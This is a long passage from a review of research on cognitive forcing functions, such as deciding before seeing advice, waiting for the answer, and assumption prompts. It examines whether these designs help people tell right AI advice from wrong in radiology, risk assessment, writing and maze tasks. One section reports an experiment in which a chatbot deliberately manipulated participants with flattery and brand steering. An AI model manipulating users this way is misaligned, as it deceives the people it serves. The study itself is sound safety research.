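In Kokje and colleagues' conditional design, people had to answer again after every disagreement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues made revising optional in *Who Goes First?* (2022). They gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to mark each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the X-ray. The other eight marked all the findings first, then pressed a button to see the AI's answers and could change their own.

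The AI was 94% accurate. Radiologists who saw its answers at once were 91% accurate, and those who decided first were 90% accurate, which was not a significant difference. The correct answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore analyzed right and wrong advice separately for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

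| Design | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the X-ray | 96% | 62% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| Radiologist decides first | 94% | 66% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answers were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. They had a higher threshold for accepting advice but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Rounding alone could explain the small fall in d′, the measure of that ability, and with eight radiologists in one group, the standard error of the 66% is four points. Fogliato and colleagues state that radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once did better when the AI was right. That is true of accuracy, but those who decided first missed fewer of the findings that were present (8% against 11%), a difference that could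 be due to chance.

The result can be explained by how rarely people who decided first changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, so their final answers were almost the same as their unaided ones. Deciding first had nearly the same effect as removing the AI, which makes this the clearest case of a forcing function that only lowered reliance.

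In the face-matching experiment, people changed their answers in 44% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The radiologists' expertise may have made them more confident, but the interfaces also differed. People matching faces had to answer the same question again with the AI's answer in view. The radiologists could move on to the next X-ray, and to revise a diagnosis they had to return to a case that already felt finished. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the radiologists' dissatisfaction with the design to the burden of reopening a diagnosis. They also cite Kirkebøen and colleagues, who found that people regret decisions more when they have reversed them, even though reversing improved the outcome.

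The study also provides a test of whether radiologists were following the AI's evidence or just its verdict. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately marked 20% of the findings just below this cutoff as present and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who decided first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They had barely revised their answers, so most of their jump must reflect real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group are a reasonable estimate of the effect of seeing the flag early. This effect was concentrated in findings that were not critical to the animal's health. The two groups marked flagged critical findings as present at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%).

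Little evidence suggests that deciding first made the radiologists examine the advice more carefully. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answers at once, but the difference was not significant. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time if they had seen its answers at once and 6% of the time if they had decided first. These rates are imprecise, but they suggest that people who saw the advice early were at least as likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt.

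### Predicting first and then predicting again

In two experiments, participants who decided first were always asked for a second answer, and neither experiment showed that deciding first made predictions less accurate. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The 531 participants practised on 14 offenders with feedback, then judged 25 with the help of a statistical tool that was right about two thirds of the time. Those who decided first gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, saw the tool's risk estimate, then answered both questions again.

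The two groups performed about equally well, but people who had answered first gave final probabilities significantly closer to the tool's. Anchoring would produce the opposite effect. The result resembles the shift towards the AI in the conditional face-matching design. One possible reason is that people who are asked the same question twice infer that they should change their answer.

People rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match the tool, even when they moved their probabilities towards it. The tool had shown them only a percentage, and many predicted a new arrest when they put its probability well below 50%. Measuring influence by probabilities would therefore show more reliance than measuring it by decisions. The overall results do not separate right from wrong predictions, so they give no d′ or c. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues remains the best evidence on how the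 two groups differed.

Green and Chen (2019) did find a benefit from predicting first, as Fogliato and colleagues note. Participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release or that borrowers would default on loans. Each estimate received a score from 0 to 1 based on how close it was to the actual outcome.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
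| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Predict first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Predict first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Predicting first improved the final scores by about 0.01, which was significant in both tasks. But people's first estimates, made before they saw the tool's estimate for that case, were already much better than those of people who never used the tool. These first estimates accounted for about 70% of the total improvement over having no tool. Comparing their own estimates with the tool's probably taught people to make better ones.

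People who predicted first benefited by becoming better at the task, but they did not give more weight to the tool's better estimates than to its worse ones. Their improvement raises the unaided accuracy used in the comparison with random ignoring. An experiment that measures unaided accuracy in people who never saw the AI would miss this improvement in skill and might attribute the higher accuracy to better use of the advice.

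### Waiting for the answer

Kokje and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2019), who studied slow algorithms, among researchers who suggest that a delay lets people engage with a task before advice can influence them. In their radiology paper, Fogliato and colleagues write that slow algorithms and advice on request improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but took more time. The claim about performance is too general, since the 2021 experiment found an improvement over explanations only where the AI was wrong.

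Waiting can also reduce reliance without making people think more, because they may treat the delay as information about the answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a paper on chatbot response times, cites Efendić and colleagues (2020), who found that people judge slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and rely on them less. People expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't take its slowness as a sign of care. If people react the same way to a forced wait, c will rise while d′ stays the same.

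This matters for the 30-second wait in the 2021 experiment, because the screen told people that the AI was processing the image. Some may have used the time to study the meal, while others may have concluded that the AI was struggling. To separate these effects, researchers could make everyone wait equally long, but tell some people that the AI is still working and others that its answer is ready and they have time to look at the case first. If the delay works by making the AI seem less competent, the first group should accept less of both right and wrong advice than the second.

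## Prompts and partial explanations: effects on right and wrong advice

People who have to wait 30 seconds for advice can spend the time on something else, but prompts and partial explanations require them to work with the advice itself before they can move on. If any kind of forcing helps people tell good advice from bad, these designs should, because working through a recommendation gives people a chance to find what is wrong with it. So far there is little evidence that they do. One prompt may have helped people find errors in AI-written plans, but several other designs had no detectable benefit, and some of the results cover only wrong advice.

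### Assumption and what-if prompts

Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review five AI-written plans, each with a draft based on it, always in the same order.

| Task | Length of AI draft | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | 45 words | None |
| Analysis of product reviews | 521 words | A wrong step in the plan |
| Persuasive essay | 651 words | None |
| Reorganised council minutes | 510 words | A missing step |
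| News summary | 118 words | Irrelevant extra steps |

Sixty people had no prompt and pressed a button to continue. Another 45 had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, 50 had to say what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed, and 59 answered both questions. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers scored the feedback as accurate if the person identified the planted error or, where there was none, did not report one.

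People with the assumption prompt did best on every measure. They accepted flawed work least often, rejected clean work least often and gave the most accurate feedback. People with the what-if prompt accepted flawed work most often and gave the least accurate feedback. People without a prompt rejected clean work most often.

Overreliance and accuracy differed statistically significantly only between the assumption prompt and the what-if prompt. Judging from the test statistics and group sizes, people with the assumption prompt accepted flawed work about 15 to 20 percentage points less often than people with the what-if prompt, and gave accurate feedback about 12 points more often. Since three of the five tasks contained errors, a gap of 18 points on those tasks would account for about 11 of the 12 points in overall accuracy. The two groups therefore probably differed by only a few points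 on the two tasks without errors.

Using either prompt, or both together, made no significant difference to overreliance, underreliance or accuracy compared with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the significant difference supporting this is between the assumption prompt and another prompt, which may have increased overreliance.

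Each prompt group differed from the control group in its own way, though both patterns could be due to chance. People with the assumption prompt accepted more of the clean work and less of the flawed work than people without a prompt. Better discrimination would produce this pattern, but a higher threshold for accepting advice could not, because it would not raise acceptance of the clean work. People with the what-if prompt accepted more of both, as if their threshold had fallen, although a designer might expect any pointed question to make users warier.

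The experiment was also too small to rule out a serious loss on right advice. If about half of all answers were wrong and answers were independent, comparing the assumption prompt with no prompt would have had an 80% chance of detecting only differences of at least about 16 percentage points on flawed work or 20 on clean work. Half of the clean work was a 45-word library notice that gave people little to object to, so most of the evidence on underreliance probably comes from one essay.

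Reviewers could also raise their accuracy score just by being more suspicious, because 60% of the work was flawed. A prompt that made people ten percentage points less likely to accept any piece of work, flawed or sound, would have raised their accuracy by two points without improving their judgment.

### A second analysis with the opposite result

The simple comparisons treat a person's five answers as if they came from five different people, which exaggerates statistical significance. An appendix therefore reports a model that accounts for repeated answers and for differences between participants and tasks, and its estimates put the prompts in the reverse of their order in the simple comparisons.

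| Prompt | Rank in the simple comparison | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| None | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (least accurate) | 58% |

In the model, the assumption prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's estimates as consistent with the simple comparison.

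Most likely, the model predicted inaccurate feedback and the appendix mislabelled the result as accurate. Reversing the labels would also explain why people did worse on the tasks with planted errors in the simple comparison but better on them in the model. It would mean, too, that people who scored higher on open-minded thinking gave more accurate feedback, which is easier to believe than the published claim that they gave less accurate feedback.

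With the labels reversed, accuracy would be 67% with the assumption prompt and 48% without one, a large benefit. But the appendix has other problems. It gives p = 0.33 for this comparison after correcting for multiple comparisons, and that correction should not raise a p-value of 0.002 so far. It also gives a smaller p-value (0.06) for the much smaller gap between the assumption prompt alone and both prompts together. Until somebody reruns the analysis, the model is not evidence that the assumption prompt helps or harms.

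### What people did with the prompts

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while they tried both prompts and the version without one. One participant did the kind of checking that forcing is supposed to encourage. This person had skimmed a draft and felt unsure how to check it. When the prompt asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI had assumed it had information missing from the source material.

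Both prompts often led people to reread the source material, though, and people with the what-if prompt still accepted more flawed work than any other group in the main experiment. Rereading the sources may be necessary for finding errors, but evidently it isn't enough. The what-if prompt asked people to trace the consequences of a changed step, but few interviewees did so, and some found the prompt tiring or said it interrupted their thinking.

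The assumption prompt may also have worked by giving people information. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote a multiple-choice question for each step of each plan, with a statement of what the step assumed and a false alternative. Someone who clicked on a flawed step could read a specific description of its assumption, which might come close to identifying the flaw. The what-if questions, by contrast, followed a fixed template. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of answering, researchers could show another group the same statements without any question.

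One of the three planted errors was a missing step. Neither prompt points directly to an omission, because both start from steps already in the plan. The paper averages each task's accuracy over all groups, so it doesn't show whether the prompts helped less with this error than with the others.

The experiment's other outcomes provide little evidence about whether people could tell good advice from bad. People with the assumption prompt were significantly more likely than the control group to change their rating of how ready the work was, but the count included changes in either direction, so a reviewer who talked herself into accepting a bad draft would count the same as one who found the error. The difference was also no longer significant in a model that accounted for repeated answers.

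Participants' opinions were also not a good guide to what worked. They rated the combined prompts as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, but answering both brought no significant improvement. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumption prompt, but the ratings did not differ significantly. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumption prompt and four the what-if prompt.

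Questions have had more success in other studies, though those studies measured different outcomes. Of the techniques Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested on novice programmers, the most effective was having them reason through the steps of a program before the interface revealed the AI's code. Ghosh and colleagues liken their assumption prompt to this technique. However, Kazemitabaar and colleagues were studying learning, and a student can learn more from AI-written code without getting better at rejecting wrong code.

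Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated the reason. The gain is relative to stated explanations rather than plain advice, and higher overall accuracy doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

### Partial explanations

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected text. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

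Comparing partial explanations with no explanation can't isolate the effect of forcing, because a partial explanation both gives people some of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. The extra information alone could reduce overreliance. For example, a user who sees part of a wrong path may notice a detour without working out the rest of the path.

The comparison with full explanations is more informative. Partial explanations leave people more to do, so if effort protected them from wrong advice, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. They did not, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than the added effort. Full explanations may have made the suggestions easier to check, which is also how Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) explains overreliance. This account fits both tasks, since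 a user can compare the suggestion with the network or the text on the screen.

A cleaner test would eventually give both groups the same information. One group would see the full explanation at once, and the other would see part of it, try to complete it, and then see the rest. Any difference between the groups would come from trying to complete the explanation, or from the time it took, and not from having less information.

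These results concern only wrong suggestions, so they can't show whether partial explanations helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them accept less of it. *AI Watchdog* cites the experiments as a reason to doubt that more reflection gives more protection, but its summary of them mentions only overreliance.

Full explanations do not always help people tell right advice from wrong either. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. These sources aren't a forcing function, because nobody has to click on them. But they let people check the AI's answer against something other than its own reasoning, which a prompt about that reasoning may not.

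The same paper cites work by Toker and Akgun as evidence that demanding tasks reduce reliance on generative AI. That finding is only about how much people rely on AI.

### Forcing when people write with AI

In most experiments on advice, people have to choose between their own answer and the AI's, but when they write, they can use both. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, by Ashktorab and colleagues, studied this with 34 people who each completed eight tasks, preparing example conversations to train a chatbot for human resources or customer support. A participant asked a question, a language model drafted an answer from a reference document, and the participant corrected the draft. Some drafts contained hallucinations, statements the model made up that the document did not support.

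The researchers tested three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First. They judged whether the finished text was accurate, complete and faithful to the document. Hallucinations significantly lowered its quality. Forcing improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations.

In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall. Here the improvement was no larger for bad drafts than for good ones, so it doesn't look like better error detection. Perhaps people who had to work with the document or compose an answer wrote better text whatever the AI gave them. Similarly, Green and Chen found that people who predicted first improved their own predictions.

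However, 34 people may be too few to show whether forcing helped more with bad drafts. Suppose half the tasks have forcing, and hallucinations appear in half the tasks with forcing and half those without. The estimated difference between forcing's effects on good and bad drafts then has twice the standard error of its estimated overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore take about four times as much data.

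Some participants who had already written a correct answer added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. For example, if an employee asked whether the company pays for home internet, a participant might correctly write that it does, then paste in a sentence from the AI that says it doesn't. The participant would then have kept the correct answer and also accepted the wrong advice, which is impossible in a yes-or-no task.

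This undermines one of the main arguments for making people answer first. Having your own answer protects you from a wrong suggestion only if you have to compare the two and pick one. Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice, is also unsuitable for this kind of writing, because the participant in the example would count as having kept her answer even though the AI's mistake ended up in the text. Researchers have to check the finished text for both the person's original answer and errors from the AI.

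Ashktorab and colleagues observed another side effect with Formulate. Participants used more of the AI's text in tasks without this step, and the researchers suggest they were probably making up for the effort they had spent earlier. If so, forcing in some tasks increased reliance in others. An experiment that compares the same people with and without forcing would then exaggerate how much forcing reduces reliance, because people would rely on the AI more than usual in the comparison tasks. Experiments that give each person only one design, such as Ghosh and colleagues' main experiment, avoid this problem.

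### Written replies to warnings

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. At set points it used tactics such as flattering them or steering them towards a particular brand, and they then had to make a decision. One group had no protection. Two groups learned about manipulation before the conversation, and one of them also had to do a writing exercise. Two other groups got warnings during the conversation, and one of them also had to write a reply to the warning.

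Without protection, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that needed no reply reduced this to 53.7%, a significant drop. Neither requiring people to reply in writing nor giving them a writing exercise before the conversation had a detectable benefit over no protection.

This doesn't prove that the written reply stopped the warning from working. Each group had only 30 people, and the two versions could have had similar effects even though only one differed significantly from the control group. But the experiment gives no evidence that the reply helped. The researchers suggest that composing a reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

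Having to give reasons could also lead people to justify what they were already inclined to do, a possibility the paper raises for the recommendations that favoured a brand. People who had to reply to warnings reported none of these messages as manipulative and followed them more often than any other group. The researchers did not test this difference for significance.

Even the success of the simple warnings can't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad, because every recommendation they had to decide on was manipulative. The warnings also didn't make participants significantly more likely to report messages that seemed manipulative. People may have become less willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions in general, without noticing what was wrong with its messages. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in noticing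 manipulation.

A second AI system decided which messages got a warning, and in use its decisions matched the experiment's script about 80% of the time. People who follow accurate warnings may reject more bad advice without getting better at spotting it themselves. Evaluating such a system requires testing how people respond when it wrongly flags honest advice.

### Biased advice about psychiatric patients

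*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (2026), by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, reports the study of 373 people who judged patients' risk of violence. Its three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's bias, which is a problem for both explanations of how forcing works.

Suppose an AI overstates the danger posed by one group of patients. People who get better at spotting its mistakes should reject more of these exaggerated warnings, so their judgments of that group and of other patients should differ less. People who just follow the AI less often should also be less influenced by its bias. If cognitive forcing had a strong effect of either kind, the bias in people's judgments should have shrunk.

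One important exception is when people share the AI's prejudice, because thinking for themselves then leads them to the same unfair judgment. In that case, neither relying less on the AI nor a forcing step that encouraged people to trust their first impressions would do much to reduce bias. An experiment can test whether people share the prejudice by having a group judge the same patients without AI.

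A measure of bias also can't replace separate results for right and wrong advice. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions studies in which forcing may even have made automation bias worse. It also notes that physicians who see too many warnings may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

### Results side by side

In the table, "n.s." means "not statistically significant", and a dash marks an outcome that the findings above do not settle. Discrimination is inferred from the direction of the results because no entry is based on a published d′.

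| Study and comparison | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues: assumption prompt against no prompt | Lower (n.s.) | Lower (n.s.) | Possibly better | Higher (n.s.); model contradicts this |
| Ghosh and colleagues: what-if prompt against no prompt | Higher (n.s.) | Lower (n.s.) | No sign of improvement | Lower (n.s.) |
| Ghosh and colleagues: both prompts against no prompt | No significant change | Lower (n.s.) | Unclear | Higher (n.s.) |
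| De Jong and colleagues: partial against no explanation | Lower | – | – | – |
| De Jong and colleagues: partial against full explanation | Higher | – | – | – |
| Danry and colleagues: questions against stated explanations | – | – | – | Higher |
| Ashktorab and colleagues: forcing against no forcing | Harm from hallucinations not significantly reduced | – | No clear improvement | Better text overall |
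| *AI Watchdog*: warning with written reply against no protection | No detectable change | Not tested | Not measurable | – |
| Vejandla and colleagues: three forcing designs | Bias from the AI not reduced | – | – | – |

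## When more thought can improve discrimination

Prompts and partial explanations demand more thought than a forced wait does, yet they have shown little sign of helping people tell right advice from wrong. For a forcing function to do that, four things have to be true:

1. It makes people think more.
2. The extra thinking produces evidence about the particular recommendation in front of them.
3. That evidence tends to differ between right and wrong recommendations.
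4. People act on the evidence.

The dual-process theory behind forcing mainly supports the first premise, which isn't enough on its own. Suppose a prompt makes the users of Interface A, from the worked example, think hard about each recommendation, but their thoughts don't depend on whether the recommendation is right. They might become stricter about all advice, which would move them towards Interface B and leave d′ at 1.03. Or stray doubts might make them reject a random quarter of the advice they would have accepted. Their acceptance would then fall from 90% to 67.5% for right advice and from 60% to 45% for wrong advice, and d′ would drop to 0.58.

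Now suppose that, after thinking, people find a fault in 42% of the wrong recommendations they would have accepted, and mistakenly think they find one in only 2% of the right ones. They would then accept 35% of wrong advice and 88% of right advice, which are the figures for Interface C. The improvement comes entirely from the difference between 42% and 2%.

### Whether people think more, and about what

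Requiring people to stop and think doesn't always make them think. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist on doctors and medical students who solved ten written cases without AI. Each case was designed to trigger a particular bias. After every case, half of the participants had to work through the checklist's questions, including whether they were sure and what the worst-case scenario would be.

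The checklist group solved 2.8 cases on average and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more, so a benefit of even half a case is unlikely. The checklist group took less than two minutes longer over the ten cases, and the difference was not significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and seemed to reason better, but talking through a problem may itself slow people down. The trial lost about three quarters of its recruits, and the 76 who remained may not be typical.

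Other medical results are mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Sherbino found that training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, while Jenkins found that mental health professionals made fewer errors after training on cognitive errors and how to counter them.

People who think more may not be thinking about the advice. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for signs that people had taken in an AI's explanations. They asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. People answered the first alone, the second with help, and the third alone again, which showed whether they had learned anything from the help.

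The table gives average changes from the first question, where 0 is no change and 1 would be a rise to a perfect score. For comparison, each person also answered questions about other facts without AI help, learning only whether their answers were right.

| Help with the second question | Gain while helped | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards on facts without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
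| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers while they had AI help. But people learned significantly more than without AI help only when they got an explanation without a recommendation, and this result held in a replication. People in that group had to work out for themselves which meal the explanation supported, while those who answered first could just accept or reject the recommendation.

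Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce overreliance because people reflect more on their own knowledge, without carefully combining it with what the AI tells them. If so, the forcing function makes people think but gives them little evidence about the advice beyond what they already knew.

Learning is only an indirect sign of checking, though. Someone could read an explanation closely enough to spot a mistake and then forget what it said. The AI in these experiments was also always right, so participants had no mistakes to find. A misleading explanation given without a recommendation might fool the people who study it most carefully.

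Thinking about the advice also requires relevant knowledge. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a dispute among medical researchers over whether diagnostic errors come mainly from biases in fast reasoning or from other flaws, such as gaps in knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think of it by slowing down. Doctors who know the field may gain more. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, doctors diagnosed kidney problems more accurately after analysing their first ideas. About a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong, although every case contained enough information to reach the right one. The study had no group that took a second look without the analysis, so it can't show how much the analysis itself contributed.

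### When checking is easier than solving

Whether thought produces useful evidence depends largely on how hard the advice is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

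If people weigh effort against reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, the effect of drawing the AI's route should depend on the size of the maze. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking the AI's route, so drawing the route should make no difference. In a large maze, following a route is much easier than finding one, so more people should check the AI's route when it is drawn.

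The results mostly fit. The drawn route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. When the AI gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace themselves, overreliance was higher than with the drawn route and no different from with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, in what works out to 45 decisions.

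In another of the studies, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change this. A reward may help only if people have some way to check the advice.

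In the last study, people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a maze that also came with an explanation but paid less. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of 100, for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. So people seem to value explanations that save effort. But the drawn route had not detectably reduced overreliance in medium mazes, so they will pay for an explanation that may not protect them from mistakes.

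These studies, too, mainly measured overreliance and did not report underreliance, so people who saw the drawn route could have become warier of all suggestions. In the largest mazes, however, they also got more answers right overall than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. General wariness would probably have lowered accuracy there, because four suggestions in five were right. Better discrimination is therefore the more likely explanation, although the comparison was exploratory.

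None of the five studies tested a forcing function, but their cost-benefit account suggests why forcing alone might not improve discrimination much. Having to wait or press a button means relying on the AI takes more time or effort, but the advice is just as hard to check. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, people who stop relying on the AI have to solve it themselves or guess. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations people can verify may make forcing more effective, because they make it easier to engage with the advice.

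### A maze path and a risk forecast

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence scores had also worked without explanations. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may have influenced their judgment. They also count the maze experiments as cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone, although the accuracy result that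 Vasconcelos and colleagues describe compares explanations only with suggestions alone.

More thought doesn't help people discriminate when they can't verify the advice, as with a forecast of whether a defendant will be arrested again. Suppose an AI predicts that a man won't be, and explains that his age and clean record counted most. A court officer can confirm both facts, but they are equally true of other men with the same profile who do get arrested. If 80 of 100 such men aren't arrested again, the prediction is right for 80 and wrong for 20, and all 100 files look alike. If a prompt makes the officer reject a quarter of these predictions, she will on average reject 20 right ones and 5 wrong ones, a quarter of each, so her discrimination within this group is zero however long she thinks.

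She could do better if she knew something the file leaves out, such as that one man has just lost his home. Thinking might then bring this to mind. So people can sometimes check a forecast, but they need evidence from outside the AI's own list of reasons.

Many tasks lie between these extremes. When an AI answers a factual question and highlights the sentence it used in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer quickly. If it highlights the phrases that made it classify a film review as positive, the reader may find them convincing even though the rest of the review is damning. Fok and Weld also point out that an AI can be right for the wrong reason. In the maze studies, a route through a wall always meant a wrong answer, but a real system sometimes gives a faulty explanation for a correct answer, so careful readers will reject some correct advice.

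Aids that make checking faster can also leave out some of the evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for judging whether an AI's answers were true. People worked faster with either short passages retrieved from the source or explanations written by a language model, with no detected loss of accuracy overall. But the explanations also included a recommended verdict, and people who relied on them missed errors. When answers combined several facts, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the full document.

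*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring how much an AI's justification helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It also states, citing the 2021 meal experiment, that forcing reduces overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. But that experiment did not test appropriate reliance, and its published averages suggest that discrimination improved somewhat. The meal task fits the verification argument fairly well, because people could notice when the AI's list of ingredients left out something on the plate.

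### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

A person who can't verify an AI's answer can still compare it with their own. This is the main argument for having people decide before they see the AI's answer, but the comparison helps only when the person and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose that in a task with two possible answers, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 75.

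| Cases out of 100 | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |

If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, the person's first answer contradicts the AI in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. If they mostly share errors, it does so in only 5. In the other 15, the same misleading feature has fooled both, so the person gets no warning. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the person and the AI agree, they are right in 60 of 65 cases (92%) if their errors are unrelated, but in 70 of 85 (82%) if they mostly share them.

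*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on correlation neglect, people's tendency to treat two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has already used a test result may count that result twice. In this model, if the AI's information overlaps moderately with the person's, a weak AI makes decisions worse, even though its advice is informative. A forcing function that made people more confident whenever the AI agreed with their first answer could add to this problem.

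People and AI often make mistakes on the same cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly on a set of forecasting questions and more modestly on predictions about social science studies. Instructing the models to reason differently or use other information did not reliably change the correlation. In the face-matching experiment with conditional advice, people's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 11% of the pairs it got right.

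Some of the errors people share with an AI come from seeing its advice. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had its help. Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice should prevent some of these errors, but it can't prevent those they would have made alone.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show mathematically that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if at least one can identify and correct the other's errors. They also show that this remains possible when people lean towards the AI's answers, as long as the two make sufficiently different mistakes.

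### Whether people act on what they find

People seem to act on obvious evidence, such as the blue routes through walls. Milder evidence may not change an answer they have already given. The doctors O'Sullivan and Schofield interviewed rarely changed their minds, although they did so slightly more often with the checklist. The veterinary radiologists who decided first revised only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's. Extra thought cannot reduce underreliance if people discover that the AI is right but keep their own answer.

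Checking can also leave people too suspicious. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, cites work by He and colleagues on AI that shows its reasoning in several steps. Showing these steps can reduce overreliance but may lead people to reject more correct advice. One possible reason is that each extra step gives the user another chance to find something that looks wrong.

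An AI's confidence scores can supply some of the evidence people need to judge its advice if the scores are higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that an AI with informative confidence scores can help people more than a more accurate AI whose scores are less informative. A prompt that drew people's attention to low-confidence advice could then improve discrimination even if they had no other way to check the advice. This prediction comes from a mathematical analysis and depends on people using the scores sensibly.

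### Designs without a recommendation

Most forcing functions still end with the AI recommending one answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller objects that these designs explain only that answer and give people little help in weighing the alternatives. He prefers hypothesis-driven support, in which the system provides evidence for and against several options and the person decides.

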